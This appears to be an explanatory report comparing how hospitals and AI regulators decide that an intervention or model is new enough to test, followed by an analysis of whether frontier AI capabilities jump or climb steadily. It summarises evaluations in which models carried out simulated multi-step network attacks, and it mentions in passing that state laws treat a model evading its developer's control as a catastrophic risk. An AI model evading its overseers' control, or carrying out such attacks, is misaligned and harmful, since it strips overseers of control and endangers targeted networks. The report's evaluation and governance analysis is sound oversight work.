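### Which criteria would have flagged four known cases?

We can also apply the criteria to cases whose outcomes are known. The table scores each case on what people could have known before the harm or lack of benefit became clear. "Yes" means the criterion would have called for a formal study. The last row shows Levine's alternative to novelty, which depends only on whether anyone has tested the intervention properly.

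| Criterion | TGN1412 | Metal-on-metal hip (ASR XL) | Vitamin C for sepsis | Keyhole gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown risk | Yes: no human had received it | Yes: no trial of this combination of features | Yes: no human had received the combination | Yes: injury rates came from open surgery |
| New technique, device or mechanism | Yes: a new way to activate human T cells | Partly: familiar features, newly combined | Partly: familiar drugs, newly combined | Yes: a laparoscope used for an open operation |
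| Distance from a validated precedent | Yes: no drug with the same action had been tested in humans | Depends on whether the precedent needs good clinical evidence | Partly: precedents for the ingredients, but not for all three together | Yes: surgeons no longer saw and handled the organs directly |
| Number of people exposed | No: six men received it | Yes, once surgeons used it widely | Not for the first patients, but later | Yes, within a few years |
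| Not properly tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mechanism criterion is least decisive for the hip and the vitamin C treatment, which both combined familiar parts in new ways. To catch such cases, a committee has to count a new combination as a new intervention, and then find a way to exempt the many harmless combinations.

The hip implant had enough precedent to pass the FDA's actual test, but a stricter rule that also required good clinical evidence for that precedent would probably have led to a trial.

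The exposure criterion would not have flagged TGN1412, because the harm happened in a trial with only eight volunteers. It would have flagged the other three only when their use was about to grow or had already grown. It would have worked better if committees had estimated future users instead of counting current ones, but in January 2016 nobody could have known how many doctors would copy Marik's treatment.

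The unknown-risk and untested criteria flag all four cases, but that doesn't make them the best criteria. These cases are in the table because something went wrong, or at least fell short of what doctors had hoped. A rule that flagged every change in medicine would also flag all four. Because the table doesn't include any ordinary harmless interventions, we can't use it to calculate a criterion's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless interventions it would flag.

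The missing rate can change which criterion a committee should prefer. Suppose doctors introduce 1,000 new interventions, of which 20 are seriously harmful. A broad criterion flags 19 of the harmful ones and 500 of the other 980, while a narrow one flags 15 and 50.

| | Harmful interventions found | Total flagged | Share of flagged interventions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad criterion | 19 of 20 | 519 | 4% |
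| Narrow criterion | 15 of 20 | 65 | 23% |

In a table of four harmful cases, the broad criterion would have about an 81% chance of flagging all four, compared with 32% for the narrow one, so it would look better even though it requires eight times as many studies. Whether catching four more harmful interventions is worth another 454 studies depends on how bad the harms are and what the studies cost, which can't be determined from the four cases.

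Four cases are also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all harmful interventions, a criterion that catches only 47% of such interventions would flag all four about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, flagging all four therefore doesn't rule out that the criterion misses more than half of harmful interventions.

Hindsight makes the scores even less reliable. Anyone who knows that TGN1412 caused multiple-organ failure will find it easy to call its mechanism new. *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation* has the same problem. It describes a scheme that rates innovations on four scales (accidental or deliberate, minor or major, simplifying or complicating, and voluntary or necessary). It suggests that the scheme might have prevented the harm from transvaginal mesh, because mesh would have counted as a major innovation that made care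 more complicated. That may be right, but mesh was rated after its harm was known, and the paper doesn't report how many safe operations would have received the same ratings.

A fairer test would start with every new procedure that a group of hospitals considered in one year, regardless of the outcome. Reviewers could score the application for each procedure without knowing the results, and researchers could then see which criteria flagged the harmful procedures and how many harmless ones they also flagged. NHS committees already receive such applications, but hospitals would also have to record how the patients fared, and Cousins and colleagues think local follow-up needs to be more rigorous.

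## How AI developers and laws decide that a model is new enough to test

AI developers face much the same problem as a hospital committee, because they change their models constantly and can't test every change thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Legislators and developers have written rules for deciding when a model needs an evaluation or a public report. Most of these rules depend on how much computation went into training the model, or on how much it differs from a model that someone has already assessed. Few depend on whether the model is new in kind.

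### Training compute

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, as the model processes data. The arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is counted in floating-point operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and to pose systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

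The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do the count. For many large language models, a simple formula is close enough:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. A provider can instead estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. At the speed and 50% utilisation in a Commission example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

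Three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips almost eight months. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is already in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027, but its main duties on large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

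The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability if one developer has better data or methods. The counting rules make the proxy less accurate. Providers can leave out experiments that helped only because staff learned a more efficient way to train, although models improve largely through such lessons. They can also leave out the training of a "teacher" model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The count also excludes anything that happens after training, such as giving the model a web browser or more time to work on a problem.

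A compute threshold most resembles the medical criterion of unknown risk, applied indirectly. Regulators can't know the risk of an untested model, so they use training compute, which tends to rise with ability. Similarly, a hospital could send every operation longer than six hours to a committee, which would catch many dangerous operations but miss dangerous ones that are short. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes a model's reach, which matches the exposure criterion, but the compute presumption doesn't take the number of users into account.

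### When a modified model counts as new

Under the EU guidelines, whether a modified model counts as new depends on who modifies it. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the result is legally the same model, however much it improves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the draft guidelines treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute needed for a model to count as general-purpose. The final version drops this rule. For models with systemic risk, the Commission instead expects providers to assess risk continuously from the start of the main training run, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. These providers can't avoid assessment by calling an update minor, but no particular update forces them to begin a full evaluation.

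A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission suggests a threshold of more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations of further training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens "only in exceptional circumstances", so the rule exempts nearly all fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task.

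This test measures a model's distance from a precedent by the compute used to change it, not by the effect of the change. The FDA's test for medical devices depends on effect, so even a small change fails if it raises a new safety question. A small round of fine-tuning that removed a model's refusal to help with weapons would use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

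The American laws use a verbal standard rather than a fraction like the Commission's. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. These laws define a frontier model as any general-purpose model over the 10²⁶ line. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same clause.

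None of the three laws defines "substantially modified". Large developers decide what counts, and must explain how they decide in a published safety framework. Most NHS policies on major modifications to an operation have a similar gap. The AI laws are somewhat better, because outsiders can read a developer's definition and complain if the developer ignores it. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to follow its own framework. From 2028, the Illinois act also requires a yearly independent audit, though the auditor will have little to check if the developer's definition is vague.

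New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Under that rule, being derived from a frontier model was a warning sign, much as being based on a recalled predicate is for a medical device. The amended law has no such clause, so a distilled model is covered only if it passes 10²⁶ operations by itself.

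### Models similar to ones already judged safe

Providers can meet their EU duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. The code normally requires independent external evaluations. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes an exception for a provider that can show its model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply. The provider compares the two models' benchmark scores and features such as their architecture. Companies rarely know enough about a competitor's model to do this, so they will usually use one of their own for comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that providers do not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

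This comparison with a reference model is the closest AI counterpart to substantial equivalence. It is stricter in one respect, because the reference model must have been shown to comply with the code, while a medical device's predicate only has to be legally on sale. But the comparison itself is weaker, because two models with similar benchmark scores could still differ in an ability nobody thought to test. Tests in monkeys misled the developers of TGN1412 in a similar way.

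Drift could also return if a provider compared a new model with an earlier one that outsiders had not evaluated. Comparing each new model with the last one they did evaluate would prevent this.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts raw compute for better training methods. The same 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy also promised tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Under a 2024 revision, the company compared each model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed, and added a separate trigger for six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

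Because the comparison is with a fixed baseline, small increases add up. If each update raises effective compute by 35%, five updates multiply it by about 4.5 (1.35⁵), so the fifth passes the fourfold threshold and triggers a full assessment. A rule that compared each update only with the one before would never trigger an assessment, because no single update comes near a fourfold rise.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports covering its models every three to six months, and if it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it discusses how the analysis changes. Regular reports work well for capabilities that grow slowly, because a report is due however small the latest step was. They are less useful for a sudden gain just after a report, because whether Anthropic discusses that gain before the next report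 depends on its own judgement of what is "significantly" more capable.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later editions rely instead on regular testing, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release and any agent that substantially advanced the frontier, including agents for internal use. It also covered updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains, and changes in how people could use a model if those changes made earlier safety reports out of date.

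Of these rules, OpenAI's last two triggers come closest to Birchley and colleagues' proposal for surgery, which is based on whether the risk profile is substantially new, whatever the cause. They cover tools and fine-tuning that uses little compute, both of which a compute threshold misses. But OpenAI can only find an unexpected gain by testing for it, so it needs to run some routine, less extensive tests on every update. The triggers also leave the decision with a company that wants to release the model, just as the Macquarie checklist relies on the surgeon who wants to operate.

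### Who decides, and when

The rules differ most in how they treat internal use and small updates.

| Trigger | Who applies it | Timing | Are small updates added up? | Closest medical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute line | Provider, with the Commission able to overrule | Often before training ends | Yes, for the provider's own training | Unknown risk, indirectly |
| EU one-third test | The company that modifies the model | When it plans or makes the change | Unclear | Distance from a precedent |
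| EU "similarly safe" model | Provider, which must show the similarity | When it would otherwise need outside evaluation | Depends on the reference model | Distance from a validated precedent |
| "Substantially modified" in US state laws | Developer, by its published method | By the time of release | Only if the developer's method does so | Distance from a precedent |
| Anthropic's former fourfold rule | Developer | During development | Yes | Distance from a fixed precedent |
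| OpenAI's unexpected gain (2025) | Developer | When tests reveal it | Not specified | Changed risk profile |

The EU requires providers to act earliest. Because a company reserves its chips before a large training run, the European Commission expects it to estimate the total computation before starting. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. The duties themselves apply to models on the EU market. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used a model only for its own research might meet neither condition.

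The American laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone never triggers a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the supervising office must agree to it. Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they review assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither duty guarantees that anyone outside the company hears about a model before staff start using it.

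That delay is risky because a model could hurt people before its release. All three states already assume this, since their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. A hospital would be taking a similar risk if it let a surgeon perform a new operation on its own staff for three months before telling the committee.

### A model just under the line

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation shows how the EU rules work together. It took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its provider did not have to notify the Commission. Suppose the model then improves in one of five ways.

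| Later change | Operations added | Total | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a short round of training | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Still under the line |
| The provider adds a longer round | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 × 10²⁴ | Over the line, so it must notify |
| The provider adds a browser and a tool for running code | None | 9 × 10²⁴ | Still under the line |
| Another company adds a round of training | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 × 10²⁴ | Less than a third, so probably no new provider |
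| Another company adds a much longer round | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 12.5 × 10²⁴ | Over a third, so a new provider, which probably has to notify |

The later training might be reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem and the developer's software rewards the ones that work. The training in the first row could improve the model's abilities much more than the training in the second row if the provider chose better problems for it, but only the second would trigger a notification.

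The models in the second and fourth rows end with the same total compute, and perhaps the same abilities. If the provider does the additional training, the model crosses the threshold. A customer who does it has used only a sixth of the original compute and so doesn't become a provider under the one-third test, while the original provider's own version stays at 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission also doesn't explain whether contributions should be added together when several companies modify the model in turn.

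Giving a model tools is the hardest case for a threshold based on training compute. With a browser and a way to run code, a model might carry out a cyberattack that it could previously only describe, even though its training compute hasn't changed. Surgeons made a comparable change when they began using hernia mesh in the pelvic floor.

Under EU law, a model below the compute threshold is still classified as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But for now, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model crosses the threshold or if it heavily modifies a model already classified, so someone outside the company would have to notice what a model below the threshold could do. Expected tool use comes up earlier only for models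 over the threshold, when a provider argues that its model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk.

California has no equivalent backstop for individual models. Like the EU, it counts later training, including reinforcement learning, so a model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would become a frontier model after another 0.6 × 10²⁵. A model that gained the same ability from tools would stay outside the law. The phrase "substantially modified" wouldn't cover it, because that applies only to models already above the threshold. The legislators knew about this limit, since they accept in their findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

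### The case for a crude trigger

Measuring a model's danger directly would be better than using compute, but a developer can't do that until the model exists. The risk criterion in medicine has the same problem. Using compute avoids it because a company knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts.

California's legislators want any future definition of a frontier model to be simple, to let developers tell early whether it covers them, and to let outsiders verify the answer. The European Commission also wanted conditions that are "simple to check", because many companies have to apply them. "Substantially modified" meets none of these aims very well, because reasonable people can disagree indefinitely about whether a modification is substantial. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations meets them better, because disputes about it are about arithmetic.

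The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations could have taken up to 11.7 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold. Outsiders can apply the formula only if the developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens. Otherwise they have to trust the developer's records. A developer could also deliberately stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴, but the model would be somewhat less capable, and the Commission could still designate it.

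A crude threshold also does less damage when crossing it only starts an inquiry. A provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence. Its safeguards don't count as evidence, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. Providers can use this procedure to correct a false alarm, though the duties apply while the Commission decides. No such procedure exists for models the threshold wrongly misses, so the threshold should be low enough that most errors are false alarms.

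The right compute threshold will keep changing as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can adjust its threshold and add benchmarks to it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature would have to enact them. A definition based on tested ability would cover the model with a browser and exclude one that gained little ability from 10²⁶ training operations. But developers would not know whether the law applied to them until they had built the model, and they would have to agree with the state on the tests.

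## Whether frontier AI capability jumps or climbs steadily

If AI models improve at a steady rate, developers can estimate when a model will gain a dangerous ability and prepare tests and safeguards in time. A capability jump, meaning a gain larger than expected from the earlier trend, could leave them unprepared. The record up to late 2026 supports both descriptions. An index that combines many tests has risen at a fairly steady rate, but on some individual tests models went from almost complete failure to success within months.

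### A steady climb on a combined index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a score is informative only in comparison with other models' scores. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

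In September 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 167. GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, scored 17 points lower, so the gain was about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Its trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was less than two points above the line, or about six weeks ahead of it.

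Before September 2024, the best scores rose by 6 points a year. Then OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6 when the previous best was 130. On Epoch's two trend lines, scores jumped nearly five points at once, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this break in four series of results. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models in each series and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. In three series, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The fourth series, from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly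 measure mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus used the index to argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend", relying on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. We can't confirm this from Epoch's September table, which has no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, but its scores aren't comparable with the public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.

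Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. The distinction matters for explaining the gains, but it doesn't change how much harm a model with a code interpreter can do.

### Network attacks and puzzle games

The best evidence for jumps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

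Ten attempts are too few to measure a completion rate well. Opus 4.6 never finished, but by the formula for uneventful surgical cases, its true completion rate could have been as high as 26%. The difference in average steps is better evidence of a real improvement. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

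A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared recent models with a longer trend. AISI estimates how long each of its smaller cyber tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

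Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A sixfold increase in a year would therefore have been a surprise under the first estimate but close to what was expected under the second. AISI said it was unclear whether the two newest models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

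Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that ordinary people can solve every game, while the best model at its launch in March scored 0.5%. The official scores since then show how fast that changed:

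| Model | Released in 2026 | Official ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Opus 5 score comes from OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, as repeated by the software company Vellum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". The scores in the table rose very fast, but in several steps, and anyone who followed them in July had some warning of September's result. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

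Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. Later levels also count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths in a five-level game. A model that finishes only the first two levels, with twice as many actions as the human, therefore scores 3/15 × 25%, or 5%. One that finishes all five with the same number of actions as the human scores 100%. The second score is 20 times higher, although the second model completed two and a half times as many levels and needed half as many actions on each.

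### From one step to a whole attack

Steady progress on small tasks can produce a sudden change on a large one. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is p³², which rises from about 3% to about 52% as p rises from 90% to 98%.

Now suppose the failure rate at each step halves with every new model:

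| Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 16% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 7% |
| 4% | 27% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 1% | 72% |

The models improve at a constant rate by one measure, but a tester who counted only completed attacks would see almost none and then a rapid rise. AISI reported results that fit this pattern. It described Mythos Preview's progress on single-skill tests as "continued improvement" and its progress on multi-step attacks as significant.

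The independence assumption leaves out several things that could make a jump larger or smaller, such as a bottleneck in the attack. If a model succeeds at 31 steps 98% of the time but at the remaining step only 10% of the time, it completes about 5% of its attacks. Improving that one step to 98% would raise the completion rate to 52%. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

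A model's failures can also be concentrated in a few attempts. Suppose a model misunderstands the network in one attempt out of ten and then fails at every step, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its success rate at each step is 90%, as in the first example, yet it completes 90% of the attacks instead of 3%. ARC Prize saw something similar in the puzzle games, where the best models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out how a game operated. Models can also notice a failed step and try again, so a model that gets better at checking its own work may complete many more attacks even if its first-try success rate at each step stays the same.

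AISI's averages give a rough test of the simple model, which assumes that every step is equally hard and that the first failure ends the attempt. Under those assumptions, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would complete about 22% of its attacks, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, would complete about 46%. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 completed none and Mythos Preview completed three. Chance could explain both shortfalls, but so could harder steps near the end. A forecaster who used the simple model would have expected Opus 4.6 to complete some attacks already.

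A combined index smooths out changes like these. Such indices use item response theory, a method that estimates a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty together. In the version Epoch used for its mathematics series, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. With a = 1 and b = 0, a rise in θ from −5 to −3 increases the chance of success from 0.7% to 5%, while a rise from −1 to 1 increases it from 27% to 73%. The two gains would be equal on the index, but the second would look like a jump to anyone watching only that question.

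An index also averages over many subjects, so a large gain in one may hardly affect it. GPT-5.5 was one of two models that exceeded AISI's cyber trends, yet its score on Epoch's index, 158.7, was slightly below the trend line for its release date. Similarly, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%. A regulator who wants to know about cyberattacks should therefore follow the cyber results and use the index only for context.

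### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about earlier models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They plotted scores against the scale of training, usually measured in compute, which several laws now use to decide which models need testing. In one example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on arithmetic with short numbers, and scores rose sharply at that size. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

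In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the scoring. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 40% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer goes from 1% to 17% to 59%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

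Later work supported parts of both arguments. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit, so scoring can't explain every jump. The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could predict this curve from weaker models if they first estimated general ability from standard benchmarks.

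Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a finer measure, such as partial credit, can often reveal progress before a coarse one does, which makes it better for forecasting. But a jump under all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice, because that score tracks the harm more closely. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps has not taken full control of the network, and a company will suffer much more if the attacker also completes the last one.

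### Harnesses and token budgets

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. OpenAI noticed that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. With a harness that kept its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

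Astra gained even more, scoring 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. Astra's score on the standard harness also depended on reasoning effort, rising from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum.

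ARC Prize has a good reason to use a plain harness, since it can test every company's models in the same way. OpenAI also benefits from a method that gives its model a higher score. But people who use a model normally get the better harness, so tests with the plain one can miss abilities that are already available to them. If testers switch to a better harness when a new model comes out, several months of progress that earlier tests missed may look like a sudden improvement in that model.

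Limits on computation can have the same effect, because testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much higher limits than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they allowed 10 million tokens per attempt instead of the usual one million. They also let models submit more than one answer, and in some runs told them whether each was correct.

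Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens, so a small fixed budget can understate the newest models' abilities the most. The Decoder describes the same pattern in AISI's network attack. GPT-4o soon stopped making progress, while the newest models kept advancing past a million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. A real attacker wouldn't always have the extra help provided in their tests, and may not learn whether a step worked. But a well-funded attacker could afford more than the usual number of tokens.

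### Tests that have become too easy

Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Only six tasks in AISI's smaller cyber suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the cap that low partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon.

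Six successes are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If the six tasks were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% under the formula for uneventful cases. Mythos Preview's true time horizon could therefore be shorter than the longest tasks it solved, or far longer than any task in the suite.

METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software tasks, has the same problem. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. Two months earlier, METR had corrected its statistical method, which cut some recent estimates by up to 20%. A change of that size is small compared with a doubling every few months, but it could make a model near the trend line appear to depart from it. AISI calculates from METR's data that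 software horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included. On that evidence, the model sped up the trend only slightly, though the limit on METR's tasks may have hidden a larger gain.

Other tests reached their limits later in the year. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, Vellum's copy of OpenAI's table gives 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for Astra. A successor can improve on Astra by at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the longest tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning take somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, and says that a reliable figure would require testing it on longer tasks.

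A test can also be too hard to give warning of a jump, because a score near zero doesn't show whether a model is close to being able to do the tasks or far from it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggested no progress since Opus 4.6, but the model could have come closer to being able to play the test's games without its score showing it.

### Which jumps were foreseeable

The rise in general ability was foreseeable, within limits. Epoch's trend line, fitted before Astra's release, came close to Astra's score. But the 90% range was nearly nine points wide, which is more than seven months of progress at the current rate. Nobody could have used the line to predict which abilities would improve most.

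Testers could have foreseen that models would complete entire network attacks, though the timing was hard to predict. Opus 4.6 was already completing half of the steps on average, and AISI had found that models got further when it gave them more tokens. Recording only finished attacks would have given testers no warning. They could have expected a finished attack within the next few generations of models if they had also recorded the average number of steps completed and where each attempt failed.

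Jumps that come from a better harness are the easiest to find early, because testers can try the harness on a model they already have. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The first result showed in the spring that low official scores partly reflected the setup, but the second showed that a harness designed for some games may not help with others.

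The 2024 break in the trend was much harder to foresee. The scores of earlier models gave no sign that reasoning models would start several points higher or improve more than twice as fast. Testers could see the higher starting point as soon as they scored o1-mini, but needed results from many later models to confirm the faster improvement. The size of the cyber gains from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was also a surprise. AISI had already shortened its estimated doubling time in February, and both models exceeded the new trend within months.

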